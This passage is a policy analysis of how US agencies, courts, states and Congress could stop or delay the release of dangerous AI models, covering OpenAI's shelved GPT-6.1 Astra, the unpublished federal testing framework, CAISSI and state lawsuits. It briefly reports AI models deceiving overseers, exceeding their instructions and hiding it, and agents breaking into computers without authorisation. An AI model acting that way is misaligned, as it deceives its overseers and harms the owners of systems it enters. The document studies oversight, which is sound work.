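| State lawsuit | A state judge | State consumer law | Over nine weeks so far in Florida | No known case |

### Companies that hold back their own models

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). The combination is worrying because a model that exceeds its instructions and then hides it is hard to catch.

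An FTC lawyer with the same test results would have had to show that the model was likely to cause substantial injury, and OpenAI's lawyers would have disputed every step. OpenAI could hold the model back simply because it didn't like the results. It could also return to the market quickly, and by November it was selling a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic's pause is broader. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models (the most capable ones) until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Under a pause on general release, Anthropic can still give a model to selected customers, as it did with Mythos, and Anthropic decides when the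 filters are good enough.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in a Fox News interview on 20 September that a company worried about its own technology could just stop, and that nobody needed to force it. He added that the government had enough tools for such problems and had used them before. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered the interview in *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026), citing Business Insider.

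His argument is a fair reply to an executive who warns of disaster while preparing the next launch. Its weakness is that a company controls only its own models. Suppose two rivals are each deciding whether to delay a launch by six weeks for more testing. Each delay is worth $40 million to each company because it lowers the risk of an accident that would damage the whole industry. But a company that delays alone loses $60 million in sales to its rival.

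If both companies delay, each gains $80 million. If only one delays, it loses $20 million and its rival gains $100 million. Each company does better by launching on time, whatever the other does, so neither delays. A rule that made both wait would leave each $80 million better off.

The companies could try to agree on a delay, but an agreement among competitors to hold back products might violate competition law. Each company must then decide alone, which is easiest when waiting would do its business little harm. OpenAI withdrew a model only a few weeks before a better one was ready, so that decision is weak evidence of what it would do if a rival were about to take its customers. Anthropic's open-ended pause is a more demanding test, but it had lasted less than a week by early December.

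Jackson credited OpenAI for scrapping the model but argued that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The people who made the decision had the best information and the most money at stake. If they had chosen to release the model, outsiders might have learned about the test results only after the launch.

### The unpublished testing framework

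The federal government looks at some models before release, if the companies let it. An executive order Trump signed on 2 June asks developers to share previews of powerful new models with the government before the public gets them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials met a 1 August deadline to write a framework for evaluating the models, but the White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

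The framework was still unpublished in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A coalition of groups from the left and right called for its publication. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the largest companies had seen a preview, while developers of open-source models were mostly left out. A company that has read the test can prepare for it, so secrecy could give established developers a head start even if the test is fair.

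The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government handed over 132 pages in September, but they revealed very little, according to AI critic Gary Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The administration later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

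Marcus describes the framework as a way of evaluating which models can be released, and argues that Trump is regulating AI while denying it. That is hard to reconcile with a voluntary scheme, but it could be partly true in practice, because a developer that wants federal contracts may not feel free to refuse a test or to launch a model that failed one. CNBC reported in July that the administration was dictating access to the most advanced models, so its requests evidently have some influence. Without seeing the framework's text, outsiders cannot tell whether it sets any consequence for releasing a model that did badly.

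### Whether CAISSI can block anything

The government's main testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department. It is the latest version of the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the institute access to new models before and after release.

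CAISSI can test a model and tell the company what it found, but it almost certainly cannot block a release. Congress has not given it that power, and the June order created a voluntary arrangement. If a company refuses to hand over a model, or launches it against CAISSI's advice, CAISSI cannot fine the company, and there is no licence for it to withdraw.

CAISSI's findings could still help someone else stop a model. Suppose CAISSI told Larch AI, the invented company from earlier sections, that its new model readily attacked other people's computers. If Larch then advertised the model as safe, the FTC could demand the test report from Larch and use it to show the claim was false. Larch's lawyers might foresee this and advise the company not to volunteer for testing.

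The centre's independence is also in doubt. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House in October, to work under Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISSI. In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (published by PBS News as *AP sources*, 2026). The same story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), noted that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

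The White House has sensible reasons to want test results quickly, especially if a model could threaten government computers. But officials who want America to win the AI race may not welcome a report that would slow the country down. They could also use a bad report against a company they dislike. If CAISI published its methods and results, outside researchers could check for both problems.

### The Justice Department

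Clayton told *Squawk Box* that crimes were a matter for the Justice Department. Prosecutors normally act after a crime, and releasing a model that may be dangerous is not in itself a crime. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires someone to have broken into a computer intentionally or knowingly. If an AI agent broke in without instructions, prosecutors would have to find a person at the company whose own knowledge and actions met that test. They would have a stronger case with evidence that executives kept running the agent after learning what it was doing.

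The department does have one power that resembles Section 13(b). Under a federal anti-fraud law, the attorney general can ask a judge to stop someone who is committing, or is "about to" commit, certain kinds of fraud. If Larch's executives planned to take subscribers' money by advertising a safety test they knew had never happened, the department could sue before launch. Unlike the FTC, it would have to show a deliberate scheme to cheat people.

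Criminal law may have more effect on the people who run AI companies than on any particular launch. An executive who might go to prison has a personal reason to ask for more testing, even if the company can pay a fine.

### Export controls

The Commerce Department can require a licence to send sensitive technology abroad, and the Biden administration tried to apply this power to AI models. A rule published in January 2025 would have required companies to get a licence before sending the weights of the most advanced closed models to most countries. It covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

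The rule controlled where a model's weights went, so even in force it would not have stopped a company from selling Americans access to the model. The company could also have served many foreign users from computers in the United States, because using a chatbot does not transfer its weights. The rule exempted models whose weights anyone could download.

Export controls can be fast because the Commerce Department can write to a single company and require a licence for a particular technology without first issuing a general rule. Such a letter could stop a transfer of weights to an overseas data centre within days. The government would need some other power to keep the model from customers at home.

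### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry to meet national defence needs. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the act's information-gathering powers to require developers of the largest models to report on their training, how they protected the weights and the results of safety tests. The order did not require developers to wait for permission to release a model. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

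His administration later considered using the act for a different purpose, to get more access to a model than its developer was willing to give. In a statement on 26 February 2026, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to invoke the act to force Anthropic to remove safeguards on military use of Claude.

That is closer to the act's purpose, which is to get the government things it needs. A president might try to use the act to hold back a model by ordering its developer to reserve computers for defence work, which would leave less capacity for a commercial launch. A ban on selling the model to the public would be much harder to justify because it would not supply the government with anything, and the developer would probably challenge it in court immediately.

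### Florida's request to stop OpenAI

Florida has asked for much more than the FTC is known to have considered. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September, the day OpenAI confirmed it was scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra, Uthmeier asked the Highlands County circuit court for a temporary injunction.

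The motion asks the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*. It also asks for orders that would:

- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT;
- bar OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent and other safeguards;
- stop the company from misrepresenting how safe, reliable and accurate ChatGPT is;
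- restrict human-like features, such as speaking in the first person, and prevent the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

Florida's statute makes this a close test of the FTC's position because, like Section 5, it forbids unfair and deceptive practices, and it requires Florida's courts to give "great weight" to how the FTC and federal courts interpret Section 5. Florida's law is stronger in one respect, because the attorney general can seek an injunction against a company that "has violated" the law, as well as one that is violating it or is likely to. The FTC has been asking Congress for that wording since 2021. Uthmeier can therefore rely on past incidents to get into court, though he still has to explain why they justify an order about future models.

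*Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the state's motion cites the attack on Hugging Face, attempted hacks of US government websites and an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health department site. The motion also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. But most of those investigated so far had not caused any known harm outside the companies, so the number is less useful for proving injury than its size suggests.

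The state also argues that OpenAI had practically asked for the order. Altman had publicly supported slowing down, and OpenAI had recently paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The state's motion says that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". As with the two rivals, a company can sincerely want the whole industry to wait and still oppose an order that applies only to itself.

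The judge could easily grant part of the motion and refuse the rest. Orders on false safety claims and the collection of children's data would be ordinary consumer law. The request about new models goes much further because it would restrict development, which happens before a release and mostly outside Florida. OpenAI could argue that a model in training has not deceived or injured any Floridian, and that a county judge should not supervise research in California. It could also point out that it had already paused the training that worried the state, though Florida would answer that OpenAI could resume at any time.

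No ruling on the motion had become public by early December, almost ten weeks after Uthmeier filed it. The wait suggests that even an urgent request under a favourable law can take longer than the time between two model releases. If the judge blocks new models, the decision will not bind a federal court, but the FTC would certainly cite it. A refusal would hurt the FTC's case most if the judge found that the incidents did not make future injury likely. A refusal based on the limits of a Florida court's authority would matter very little to the FTC's case, because federal courts do not face those limits in California.

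### Eight more states

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI. They accuse it of breaking state consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults, according to the Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026). The states coordinated their complaints and share lawyers, but each filed in its own state court, Bernard and Hendrix explained. With Florida's case, nine courts may consider many of the same claims in parallel.

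The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims. Their examples include its unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research and the age ratings it gave its app. They also accuse it of testing too little between releases. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

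If the states prove deception, OpenAI could correct its claims and still launch its next model, as it could after losing a similar FTC case. But Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A win on that count could lead to an order about how the company tests unreleased models, even if the order didn't stop it from selling them.

OpenAI faces nine lawsuits, and a strict order in any one of them might change the product everywhere, because a company can hardly build a separate model for one state, such as Iowa. But the courts could reach conflicting results, and large cases like these move slowly. In October 2023, dozens of states sued Meta over harm to young users, and the landmark settlement with the company came in August 2026, according to Bernard and Hendrix.

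State legislatures could write a clearer rule. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have barred developers from releasing a large model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law he signed a year later requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report on a new model when they release it, but it does not require them to get permission.

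### An aviation regulator for AI

Some AI company leaders want the federal government to have the power to stop them. Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic CEO Calls for FAA-Style Authority to Block AI Model Releases* reported that Amodei had called for a body like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that could block a dangerous release or reverse it afterwards. The source is weak and describes its own account as unconfirmed, but the position fits what Amodei has written elsewhere. In a September blog post, he proposed independent safety monitors inside the leading companies and called for stronger regulation. 凤凰网 reported that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the post. Microsoft also called for mandatory testing in December.

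The comparison to the FAA covers two powers, certifying a new type of aircraft before it can carry passengers and grounding aircraft already flying. Certifying a new type commonly takes five to nine years. AI developers release models every few weeks, so an AI regulator would have to work much faster or approve a whole family of models at once.

Approval also does not guarantee safety. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, relying on Boeing's own staff for much of the work, before two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. It then grounded the planes for 20 months. A regulator could similarly suspend a model that runs on the company's servers, but not downloaded copies.

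The best argument for a federal power is that it would bind companies that don't volunteer. In the example of the two rivals, a regulator that made both wait would remove the $60 million penalty for being careful. It would also give the decision to someone who doesn't profit from the launch, as Jackson wanted. And creating a federal power would be more honest than stretching consumer protection law to cover something Congress never described.

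Andrew Ferguson makes the usual objection, that regulation would be a "moat" for the companies asking for it. Anthropic already tests its models, so an outside review would probably burden it much less than it would a start-up. Congress could reduce the problem by covering only the handful of models trained with the most computing power, but that would also leave out a small model that turned out to be dangerous.

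A more serious worry is who would run the regulator. An official who can keep a chatbot off the market can also demand that it give different answers about politics, and the company might agree so that it can launch. Courts would treat such a demand as a First Amendment problem, but only if the company was willing to sue. The secrecy around the current framework and the White House's control over CAISSI make this risk hard to dismiss. A regulator with published standards, short deadlines and a quick appeal to a judge would be safer, though it would also lose some cases it ought to win.

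In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and would forbid them from releasing a model if they refused. The fine would be at least $1 million a day. If Larch sold its model for six weeks without taking part, it would owe at least $42 million. The maximum for breaking an FTC order over the same six weeks would be about $2.2 million, with each day counted as a separate violation.

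The bill would punish a company for skipping the test but would not require the model to pass. The department would also have to give Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. A separate proposal, which Tech Jack Solutions calls the GAAIA, would create a $100 million federal standards body without explicit power to review models before release.

Neither has become law, and the president has shown little interest in signing something stronger. In September he played down the need for new guardrails while AI executives asked for more oversight (Scripps News, *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation*, 2026). Even if Congress acted, the new regulator would have to hire people who can tell a dangerous model from an unreliable one, and most of them work for the companies it would regulate.
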